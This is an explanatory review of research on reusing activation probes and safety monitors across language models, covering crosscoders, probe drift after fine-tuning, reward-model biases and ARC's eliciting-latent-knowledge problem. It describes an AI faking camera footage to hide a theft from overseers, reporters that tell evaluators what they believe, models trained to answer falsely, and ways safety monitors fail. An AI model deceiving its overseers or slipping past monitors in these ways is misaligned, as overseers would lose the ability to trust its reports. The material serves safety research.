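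Some of the reserved features were meaningful. One feature in Qwen controls how closely its answers follow Chinese Communist Party narratives. When the researchers strengthened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square with something like propaganda, and when they reversed it, the answer became more truthful. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

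### How a shared concept can look exclusive

False exclusives can come from a crosscoder's training penalty as well as from the quota. Some earlier crosscoders penalised the size of each feature's contribution, which can shrink a feature's weaker direction to zero, so a concept that one model represents only faintly appears to be absent from it. Jiralerspong and Bricken followed Minder and colleagues in limiting the number of active features instead, which removes the pressure to shrink weak directions.

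To see how many errors remained, Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. The reserved places helped the crosscoder find more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts placed in one model's section, and others matched no concept. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

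For real models, the researchers checked the exclusive features without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear stitching map between the two models and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then added the original direction to one model and the translated direction to the other. Another language model rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means that the effect didn't transfer. Features from the reserved sections scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The political and copyright features all scored 5.

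This check can also score a shared concept as exclusive to one model. The Greek steering vector that Chen and colleagues stitched into Gemma-2-9B would have received a high exclusivity score, even though that model has its own Greek direction. The features also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan in only two or three.

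Jiralerspong and Bricken write that Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the Communist Party but lacks a direct linear analogue of Qwen's direction. Their study therefore shows features that another model seems to lack in this form. The two models are about the same size, so the differences probably reflect training rather than capacity. The features they highlight can also be described in words, since the researchers found them by reading descriptions that a language model had written.

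The method is also poor at finding strict ontology mismatch because it relies on reading descriptions, and the teachability filter in the chess study has much the same problem. A feature with no short description in familiar concepts would probably look uninterpretable. The researchers set uninterpretable features aside along with the dead and false ones, but some of the uninterpretable ones could be real concepts. To find out, researchers would have to try to predict when such a feature is active from the other model's activations, using increasingly flexible functions, and check whether even the best prediction fails on new text.

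## When a probe fails in a new model, is the concept missing?

Engineers who reuse a probe usually apply it to the new model without first comparing the two models' features one by one. Sometimes the probe's AUROC falls to about 50%. Either the new model lacks the concept, or it represents the concept in a way the old probe can't detect. The obvious check is to train a fresh probe on the new model, but it is easy to read too much into either a success or a failure.

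### How much survives when nobody retrains the probe

Bakker and Louizos tested their anchored probes on three kinds of task:

- In the trivia tasks, a model answers multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), SciQ (science) or MMLU (general knowledge). One probe predicts which option the model will choose, and another predicts which option is correct.
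- In the safety tasks, a model answers 1,000 prompts from one of two collections, BeaverTails or Toxic-chat. A classifier called Llama Guard labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label from the model's activations.
- In the maths task, the probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution to a problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and predicts whether the finished solution will be correct.

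The experiments used 300 anchors for trivia and maths and 600 for safety. The trivia and safety tasks used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two from Llama, three from Qwen and one from Mistral. Several of these solved too few maths problems to give a probe enough examples, so the maths task used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

Each model was the target in turn, and the frozen probes came from the other models. The researchers chose among these probes by testing each on the remaining source models, and they used the target's labels only to compute the final AUROC. The last column of the table gives the share of the above-chance AUROC that remained after transfer.

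| What the probe predicts | Probe trained on the target | Transferred probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option the model will choose | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| The correct option | 93.7% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| Whether the answer is unsafe | 91.2% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Whether the solution will be correct | 81.8% | 78.0% | 88.1% |

These averages make a monitor look better than it would be in practice. With false alarms on 10% of safe answers, a probe trained on the target model catches 82% of the unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts, while a transferred probe catches 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the figures are 66% and 53%.

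A comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B shows that a failed transfer can be misleading. Both models have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so an ordinary probe trained on one runs on the other without translation. Across the trivia tasks, ordinary probes transferred this way had an average AUROC of 48.0%, no better than guessing, while anchored probes averaged 94.0%. In the most extreme case, Llama's ordinary probe for the correct SciQ answer scored 19.6% on Mistral, while the anchored version scored 97.5%. Someone who saw only the ordinary probes' results might have concluded that Mistral had no concept of a correct answer, or had it backwards.

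A probe can fail because of the scale of its inputs. Bakker and Louizos also trained small neural networks as safety probes on the anchored coordinates. These transferred badly when they rescaled the inputs using averages and spreads from the source model, with average AUROCs of 57.7% on BeaverTails and 62.9% on Toxic-chat. When they instead used those from the target model's own anchors, which requires no labels, the AUROCs rose to 76.5% and 78.0%.

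### Failures where the target's own probe works

Some anchored probes failed too, most clearly on the maths task with GPT-OSS-20B, which was not among the four source models. The transferred probes had an AUROC of 52.4% when trained on 2,000 examples and 53.1% when trained on 1,000. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 78.7% and 78.5%.

A linear probe could predict correctness from GPT-OSS's activations about as well as from the other models' activations, so these figures don't show that GPT-OSS lacks a concept of a correct solution. The decision rule that the transferred probe had learned on the source models failed on GPT-OSS. The anchors still seem useful for GPT-OSS on at least one other task, since transferred probes for the correct trivia answer averaged 94.4% on it.

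Bakker and Louizos point out that GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths task, which means it sends each token through only some of its components. This routing might change its activations in ways that break the old rule, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of other differences. GPT-OSS also ran at its medium reasoning setting, so its first 128 tokens may have been a different kind of text from the opening of the source models' solutions.

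Probes from the other five models failed similarly on Llama-3.2-3B in the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, with an average AUROC of 46.4%, although its own probe worked well. The model was also the least accurate of the six on these questions, choosing the correct option only 55.8% of the time.

That low accuracy suggests an explanation that Bakker and Louizos did not test. An accurate model usually chooses the correct option, so a probe trained to find the correct option may partly learn to find the one the model is about to choose. On another model, such a probe would be only about as good as that model's answers. If it detected only the chosen option, and did so perfectly, its AUROC would equal the model's accuracy when each option is correct equally often. Its AUROC would be somewhat higher if its score also reflected the model's confidence.

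The results roughly fit this explanation. On the two-choice tests, the six models' average accuracy was 68.8% on TruthfulQA, 87.4% on MMLU and 95.8% on SciQ. Transferred probes, averaged over all sources, had AUROCs of 72.5%, 95.9% and 99.2% on the same tests. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia test, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of the probes transferred to it was 0.976. Harder questions could lower both numbers for other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if the explanation is right, the transferred rule still found the model's choice in Llama-3.2-3B, where that choice was no longer a good proxy for the truth.

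Other failures occurred in only one direction between two models. On BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B's safety probe had an AUROC of 82.9% when applied to Mistral-7B, but Mistral's probe had only 42.9% on Llama. Mistral's probe also transferred poorly to most other models on this dataset, although probes from other models worked on Mistral. This asymmetry could come from a difference in concepts, or from Mistral's probe having learned some peculiarity of Mistral's answers.

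A probe can also perform worse on new data when the model stays the same. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on BeaverTails and tested them on Toxic-chat in the same model. Their average AUROC was 70.2%, compared with 87.5% for probes trained on Toxic-chat. A difference between two models' ontologies can't explain that gap.

Overall similarity between models would not have predicted which transfers failed. The rank correlation between how similarly two models arranged the safety anchors and how well probes transferred between them was only 0.15. Probes transferred slightly better between models from the same family, with an average AUROC of 84.9%, compared with 80.8% for other pairs.

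### What a working new probe leaves open

A successful new probe shows only that some function of the target's activations agrees with the labels on the test data. It doesn't establish that the target has the same concept as the source, because that function may track a correlate of the concept, as with the truth probes that tracked obedience.

In the maths task, difficulty is one possible correlate of correctness. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so a probe that detected how hard a problem looks would predict correctness fairly well without detecting whether any step of the solution was valid. The probes trained on GPT-OSS could be doing this, as could those trained on the source models. If both are, the failed transfer would only be evidence about how the models represent difficulty.

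Llama-3.2-3B's own probe identified the correct TruthfulQA answers well, but the model chose them only slightly more often than chance. The model may represent which answer is true without using this when answering, or the probe may detect something about the wording of true answers in TruthfulQA. In either case, the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the concept in the way a more accurate model might.

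There is also some evidence that a new probe's advantage over a transferred one comes partly from unreliable cues. Bakker and Louizos switched to a shorter trivia prompt without retraining any probes. Anchored probes trained on the target lost 8.1 points of AUROC on average when predicting the correct option, while transferred probes changed by 1.1 points. They tentatively suggest that the best same-model probes use features that are "predictive but brittle". If so, the gap between the probes overstates how much of the concept was lost in the transfer.

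A working new probe therefore removes a reason to think the concept is missing, but it is weak evidence that the concept is present. Success on test cases that separate the concept from its likely correlates, such as easy problems with wrong solutions and hard problems with right ones, would be stronger evidence.

### From a small model to a large one, and back

Bakker and Louizos also moved probes among three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These probes predicted the correct option in two-choice MMLU questions. Each row of the table shows how one model's probe performed on all three.

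| Probe trained on | Applied to 1B | Applied to 8B | Applied to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 68.2% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| 8B | 51.2% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| 70B | 50.5% | 76.0% | 96.0% |

The 1B model's probe works much better on the 70B model than on the model it came from, and almost as well as the 70B model's own probe. Bakker and Louizos suggest that engineers could develop a probe on the small model with little compute and then use it on the large one. The result is hard to explain if the probe reads knowledge of the answers, since the small model seems to have little such knowledge. It makes more sense if the probe reads something like which option the model favours, which becomes a better guide to the truth as models become more knowledgeable. In that case, the probe would be least useful on questions that the large model confidently gets wrong, which are the ones where engineers most need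 it.

In the other direction, the 70B model's probe is no better than guessing on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos think probes trained on larger models may rely on richer distinctions that are "absent or encoded differently" in the small one. Absent distinctions would be an ontology mismatch and differently encoded ones a coordinate mismatch, but the experiment doesn't show which explains the failure.

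A missing concept is more plausible here than it was for GPT-OSS, because even the 1B model's own probe reached only 68.2%. But a model can have the concept of a correct answer even if it lacks the answers themselves, just as a person can know what a capital is without knowing the capital of Mongolia. To distinguish a missing concept from missing answers, researchers could repeat the test using only questions that the 1B model reliably answers correctly. If the 70B model's probe still failed on those, missing answers would no longer be a good explanation.

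### Probes that fail after a small update

A concept is least likely to be missing when the new model is a lightly modified copy of the original, so failures there show how much a probe's performance can drop for other reasons. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates were quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

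Quantisation did little harm to the probes. AUROC fell by at least 5 points in only 1.9% of the 840 tests on quantised models, and no probe fell below 70%. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 5 points in 43% of the LoRA tests and 54% of the QLoRA tests, and about one probe in seven fell below 70%.

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, the AUROC of probes for personal information fell by at least 5 points in 57% of tests. The figure was 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations (using artificial examples) and 8% for probes that separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound similar. This last group stayed fairly stable even after safety training, so retraining a behaviour didn't necessarily spoil the matching probe. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions in which activations vary little,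 which fine-tuning can displace more easily. But two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to handle personal information differently.

In almost all these cases the information was still there. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also fitted maps from the updated activations back to the original ones, using the same unlabelled prompts in both versions of the model, and then applied the old probes. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the maps repaired all of them. Recovering half of the loss counted as a repair, which is a fairly lenient standard, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. Probes for personal information returned to between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% before the update. Maps fitted to randomly mismatched pairs of prompts made the results worse, so the repair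 depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

Duan describes the losses as drift rather than erasure. This seems right for these updates, but the study covered only two models, and the updates were small compared with the differences between separately trained models. The repairs also don't show whether the original probes detected the intended concept, since the maps would restore any correlate those probes relied on.

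Bakker and Louizos ran a similar test with the same unsafe and similar-sounding prompts, and their results suggest this kind of probe is less stable than Duan's figures imply. After the models were briefly trained to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC on Qwen2.5-3B and 5 to 8 on Qwen2.5-7B. Anchored probes that combined several layers lost 3 to 4 points on the smaller model and about 1 point or less on the larger one. How far a probe drifts evidently depends on the details of the update as well as on the concept.

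### Reward models that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Reward models allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can train two different language models on the same human preferences. Any difference in what the resulting reward models score highly must then come from the original language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ten leading openly released reward models, all built on either Llama or Gemma.

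Each reward model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question had 54 versions, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. Psychologists had already sorted many of the words into agency, which covers individual goals and achievement ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, while those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. This difference is moderate, but it was visible among the highest-scoring words, which matter most when developers train a model to maximise the reward. On average, the ten words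 that a Gemma-based reward model scored highest included five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

These ten reward models had different developers and different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing.

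Training on more data, roughly 100,000 comparisons from another collection, mostly removed the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training. A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap. However, their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved its leanings too.

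Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models themselves. For each word, they took the probability p that Gemma would give it as the answer and the probability q that Llama would, and computed

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

If Llama gives a word a probability of 50% and Gemma gives it 10%, the word scores 0.3 × log 5, or about 0.48. Words that both models give very low probabilities score close to zero, however large the ratio between the two probabilities. The researchers compared three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, and "freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairs. The same preferences for agency and communion words appeared in versions of the two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

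Gemma and Llama evidently both have the concepts of freedom and love but weight them differently. The gap most likely persists because ordinary preference data contain few comparisons that would settle which is better, so the ranking depends on the starting model. Similarly, in the vault example, the fitting data allowed two solutions, and the larger feature determined which one was learned. A developer who replaces one reward model with another trained on the same preferences may therefore change what the system is rewarded for, even if the two score equally well on a benchmark.

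Most of the study's evidence comes from one-word answers, and it covers only a few kinds of value in a few model families. It also can't show which reward model is mistaken, because the question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer.

### What would count as a real mismatch?

To demonstrate an ontology mismatch, researchers would have to rule out these other causes of failure. Suppose the source model distinguishes lies from honest mistakes and the target model merges them. On false statements matched for topic, wording and length, a linear probe on the source might reach 95% accuracy with a few hundred labels. Transferred probes should stay near 50% on the target whatever method engineers use to translate them, and so should new probes trained on the target at every layer, including small neural networks trained on many thousands of labels. The statements have to be matched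 because, on ordinary text, a new probe could reach a respectable AUROC by using correlates such as topic. Probes for other concepts should transfer normally between the two models, which would show that the translation works.

The pattern would be different if the concept were a long, messy function of the target's concepts. New probes on the target would eventually work, but they would need far more labels and a much larger network than probes on the source need. If a classifier trained only on the input text learned the concept as easily as a probe on the target's activations, the target's concepts would be contributing little.

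To show that the target has a concept the source lacks, a probe trained on the target's activations would have to work while every probe trained on the source's activations failed. The Llama 70B and 1B models come closest to this, since their own probes reached AUROCs of 96.0% and 68.2%, but nobody has yet shown that larger probes on the 1B model would also fail, or that the model lacks more than the answers. GPT-OSS doesn't fit any of these patterns, because a linear probe trained on 1,000 of its own solutions worked about as well as one trained on 2,000.

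A split concept might not cause a measurable failure. If the test labels treat carbon-12 and carbon-14 diamonds alike, a probe that ignores the difference keeps its high AUROC. The mismatch would show up only if someone labelled the two kinds separately, which would require knowing that the target distinguishes them.

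## How does this relate to eliciting latent knowledge?

Researchers can test a lie detector on lies they wrote themselves, because they know the right labels. But in the cases that matter most, such as a theft too sophisticated for anyone to notice, no human knows the right label, even if the AI does. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for ARC, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI to reveal what it knows in such cases. This problem is usually called ELK, and a large part of it is ontology mismatch.

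### The SmartVault

Their main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI operates it because it is too complicated for a person. A learned predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to them. The search could find actions that let the diamond disappear while a convincing picture covers the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

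To predict the faked video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The engineers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people can label the answers with confidence. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in the hard cases.

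To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables (nodes) joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The human's net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Two kinds of reporter would then do equally well in training:

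- The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's nodes, works out which of the human's categories its position belongs to, and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude.

In the easy cases, a human would reach the correct conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. In the sophisticated theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

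Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of both claims. They call an agent an evaluation simulator if it gives whatever answer its evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others may still produce an evaluation simulator. Their example is an agent that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the agent may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion, which will be wrong about code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see.

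The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour one kind of computation over another, or that use the agent's activations as well as its answers.

### Why better labels lead to ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues develop their argument as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a conceivable situation in which it would fail. One such situation is enough to defeat the method, even if it is unlikely, because ARC wants a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. The builder first tries to collect labels that the human simulator would get wrong.

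A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and the observers don't think of it. A reporter that imitates the observers will then give the wrong answer. But the operator's trick still makes sense in human concepts, so a reporter that imitates an extremely careful human, who checks for all hundred flaws, will match every label. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human.

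The builder can respond by using AI assistants to speed up science until people understand the physics too. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor, so people may not be able to catch up within that limit.

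The builder's last resort is to search directly for the changes to the human's Bayes net that would make its predictions most accurate, and have people label the videos using the improved net. The breaker objects that there may be an ontology mismatch, because the best net for predicting video may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People would then have an excellent model of the vault without knowing how to use it to tell whether the diamond is there.

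Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the part of ELK in which the AI reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds to the human's in some way, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They don't consider this hopeless. If aliens gave us the code of a simulation that contained our world, finding the tables and people in it might take years, but the right match might be obvious once found. The difficulty is saying in advance how to recognise the right match in an arbitrary model.

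Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch. An AI might use lower-level concepts than people do, representing atoms where people think of solid objects, so that "diamond" would be a long function of the AI's concepts. It might use higher-level ones, for example predicting a society's future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They are most worried about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts are neither higher nor lower and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. They thought the language models of 2021 might already do some of their reasoning this way.

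They were very unsure how much ontology identification matters, estimating that it could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Much of the rest comes from predictors that contain their own learning or goal-directed processes.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

When the labels can't separate the two reporters, engineers might still separate them by how they compute their answers. A penalty on complexity seems promising because the direct translator only needs a mapping between two sets of concepts, while the human simulator needs a model of how people think. But for a large enough predictor, the human simulator may be simpler, because the model of how people think has a fixed size and the mapping may grow with the predictor. For example, if the predictor represents the world as fields, defining "person" may require first defining atoms, molecules and solid objects.

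A penalty on computation has a similar weakness. The direct translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning to answer even one question. But if the predictor has ten trillion nodes, looking through them may take longer than simulating the human. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because a cleverly chosen set of questions might make the simulation require more computation than direct translation.

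*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The human simulator reads only the predictor's inputs and the video it predicts, so it would work with any predictor that represents these in the same way. The direct translator relies on particular internal nodes and would produce nonsense if they changed. This penalty fails too, because a human simulator could check whether it was attached to the expected predictor and output nonsense if it wasn't. But the reasoning behind the penalty also applies to reused probes. Engineers usually welcome a probe that transfers between models, but it may transfer to every model only because it reads something superficial that they all preserve.

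In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal only had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already published, and ARC found new counterexamples to most of the main approaches.

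In one winning proposal, a robber covers the camera with a fake picture in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the change happens between two frames. The direct translator's answer stays the same throughout, but the human simulator's answer changes when the switch becomes too fast to see. Engineers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change. However, a predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would change the activations only slightly but reverse the sentence's meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

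Other proposals reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. True answers about the vault should help more than answers that reflect a human's mistaken beliefs. But a reporter could also encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

### The correspondence in symbols

Christiano had earlier worked out a more formal version of the problem. The human's model of the world consists of a set S of possible histories, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. The AI has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′. When an ideal human sees a video ω, they work out which histories could have produced it and answer a question q from the result:

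HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI should instead draw its own conclusions and then translate them. This requires a correspondence c, which turns each history in the AI's concepts into one in the human's:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

There is also an indirect way to get from the AI's concepts to the human's:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The correspondence c* takes a history in the AI's concepts, works out what the camera would show, and returns what a human would infer from that. Suppose the AI distinguishes a real diamond from a hacked camera that shows one. The correspondence c preserves this distinction, but c* translates both cases as "there is a diamond", because the videos are the same and people normally trust the camera.

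Christiano worried that c might be complicated, whereas c* needs only the two models of the world. He wasn't certain that c* would be easier to learn, because learning c may save work elsewhere. The AI's model and c together already determine much of the human's model.

Even the right correspondence between the AI's concepts and the human's discards information. If the AI has a concept of bacteria and the human doesn't, the translation can convey that Alice is ill, but not why. Christiano at first considered this a severe problem, but later came to think it was probably manageable, because events that people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand. This tentatively answers the worry about concepts missing from the source, but it works only if someone asks about those consequences, and a single reused probe measures only one thing.

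### A stitching map is a simulator of the source

The comparison with reused probes becomes exact if we replace the human with the source and the predictor with the target.

| Eliciting latent knowledge | Reusing a probe through a translation map |
|---|---|
| Human | Source |
| Predictor | Target |
| Reporter | Translation map followed by the source's probe |
| Human answers used as labels | The source's activations |
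| Human simulator | A map that gives the source's actual activation |
| Direct translator | A map that gives the activation the source would have if it recognised the situation correctly |

Let s(x) and t(x) be the source's and the target's activations on an input x. As explained earlier, the map that best predicts the source's activations is the conditional average

f*(t) = E[s(x) | t(x) = t]

f* has the same structure as c*. Both take a state of the more capable system and return the other system's response to the observations or inputs that accompany that state. They differ only in their output, which is an average activation for f* and a probability distribution for c*. For the faked diamond, f* returns whatever the source computes when it is given the fake. The direct translator would return the source's "no diamond" activation, but the source never produces that activation when it is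 fooled, so the fitting data contain no example of it for such a fake.

In this respect, stitching is worse off than the case ARC describes. The SmartVault engineers train only on cases that people can judge confidently, so the two reporters do equally well. Stitching usually uses large amounts of unselected text, on which the source makes mistakes, and each mistake that the target's activations can predict favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that dishonesty is certain in a similar situation, although their theorem concerns ideally capable agents, not affine maps.

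A more flexible map usually has a lower fitting error, but it may do so by copying the source's mistakes more exactly. Engineers who choose the map with the lowest error could therefore make the transferred probe less truthful.

Training a new probe on the target with human labels avoids copying the source, but the new probe is also a reporter, which brings back the original problem. It may learn to predict how its labellers would answer instead of reporting the target's latent knowledge.

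### How reuse differs from ELK

Engineers have full access to the source, but nobody can inspect the Bayes net in a person's head, if there is one. Engineers can find the feature that the source's probe reads and search for inputs that activate it, such as a photograph of a diamond. They can also run the source on as many inputs as they like, whereas human labels are slow and expensive to collect. This makes the source's mistakes easier to find, but only on inputs where someone knows the right answer. Without labels, running the source on more videos only shows more accurately what it would answer.

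If engineers have access to the source and it can process the same input, they can run it and read the original probe. A perfect stitching map would return the same score, so simulating the source would save only the compute needed to run a second model. A more interesting reason to read the target's activations is that the target may have knowledge the source lacks, but f* uses that knowledge only to predict the source. Engineers can't run the source on the same input when the target has information that the source never receives, such as a private instruction. In that case, the map can give only the average of what the source would compute on the inputs that fit the target's activation.

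The two systems may also have much more in common than a person and a superhuman predictor. Language models learn from similar text, and many of their concepts seem to match. ARC's argument against penalising complexity requires the predictor to be much larger than the human's model. Between two language models of similar size, the direct translation may be little more than a rotation, which a simple map would probably capture. But systems with similar training may share blind spots, which comparing them won't reveal.

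### Language models with planted falsehoods

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment on ELK, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he judges whether a review is positive by looking for words from a list. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of 12 question sets and eight base models with up to 12 billion parameters.

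The researchers then trained linear probes to detect correct answers, using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's own answers follow his mistaken rules. This imitates the SmartVault, where people have reliable labels only for easy cases in which the AI's output is also trustworthy.

The best type of probe predicted the truth with an average AUROC of 79%. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers reached 53%, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 87%, so the transferred probe recovered about 75% of the difference. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The same type of probe recovered 92% of the difference on film and product reviews but only 40% on science questions.

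Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output, as the probe for the secret bit did at the final layer of Gemma-2-9B. Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without examples of them. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs on each new question were by comparison. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 95%.

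These results are encouraging for one part of ELK. A probe trained on easy, truthful cases could have tracked either the truth or the model's output, and it mostly tracked the truth. But the experiment doesn't test ontology mismatch, because the falsehoods are all stated in familiar concepts. To answer as Bob in the addition task, the model has to compute the correct sum before it can increase the first digit. The concept the probe was trained to detect is therefore a step in computing the wrong answer. Training also changed only a small set of added weights in most of the models, and every model still had to compute the truth to answer as Alice.

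There was no human simulator to detect either, because the labels on Alice's questions were correct even when the questions were hard, so imitating the labeller and reporting the truth would have given the same result. A test of ontology mismatch would need a model that predicts well without any simple representation of the correct answer, and labels from someone who is sometimes fooled.

More recent work has mostly left this gap open. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, and acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside. They write that without this assumption, it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model of the world.

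*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, including each evaluator's quality in the model's input, and then asking for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This could work if the model can learn from the differences between good and bad evaluators what a better one would notice. But if all the evaluators lack the same concept, their differences may contain little information about it.

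### Can some translation always make the labels true?

One critic of ARC's approach argues that even a reporter that translates honestly might be useless. Logicians distinguish a sentence from its interpretation, which specifies what each word refers to. Training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's internal states that makes the human's answers true. There may be a great many such interpretations, and under one of them "diamond" might refer to whatever the predictor uses to represent eggs. The predictor doesn't correct such misreadings the way speakers of a foreign language can correct a learner.

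By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. So even a set of false answers has an interpretation that makes them all true, as long as the set doesn't contradict itself.

Linear probes have the same problem on a smaller scale. If engineers label 300 inputs by tossing a coin, and no input's activation is a weighted sum of the others, some linear probe reproduces all 300 labels. Testing the probe on new inputs should reveal the problem, because it should do no better than guessing on them.

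Testing on new inputs is a weaker safeguard when the map is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers test such a claim by mapping the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, changing the activations, and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, for any algorithm and any deep network, some map aligns the two perfectly. In its experiments, maps achieved nearly perfect scores even on networks with random weights, and they continued to work on unseen test data. Those networks had learned nothing, so the maps must have done most of the computation themselves.

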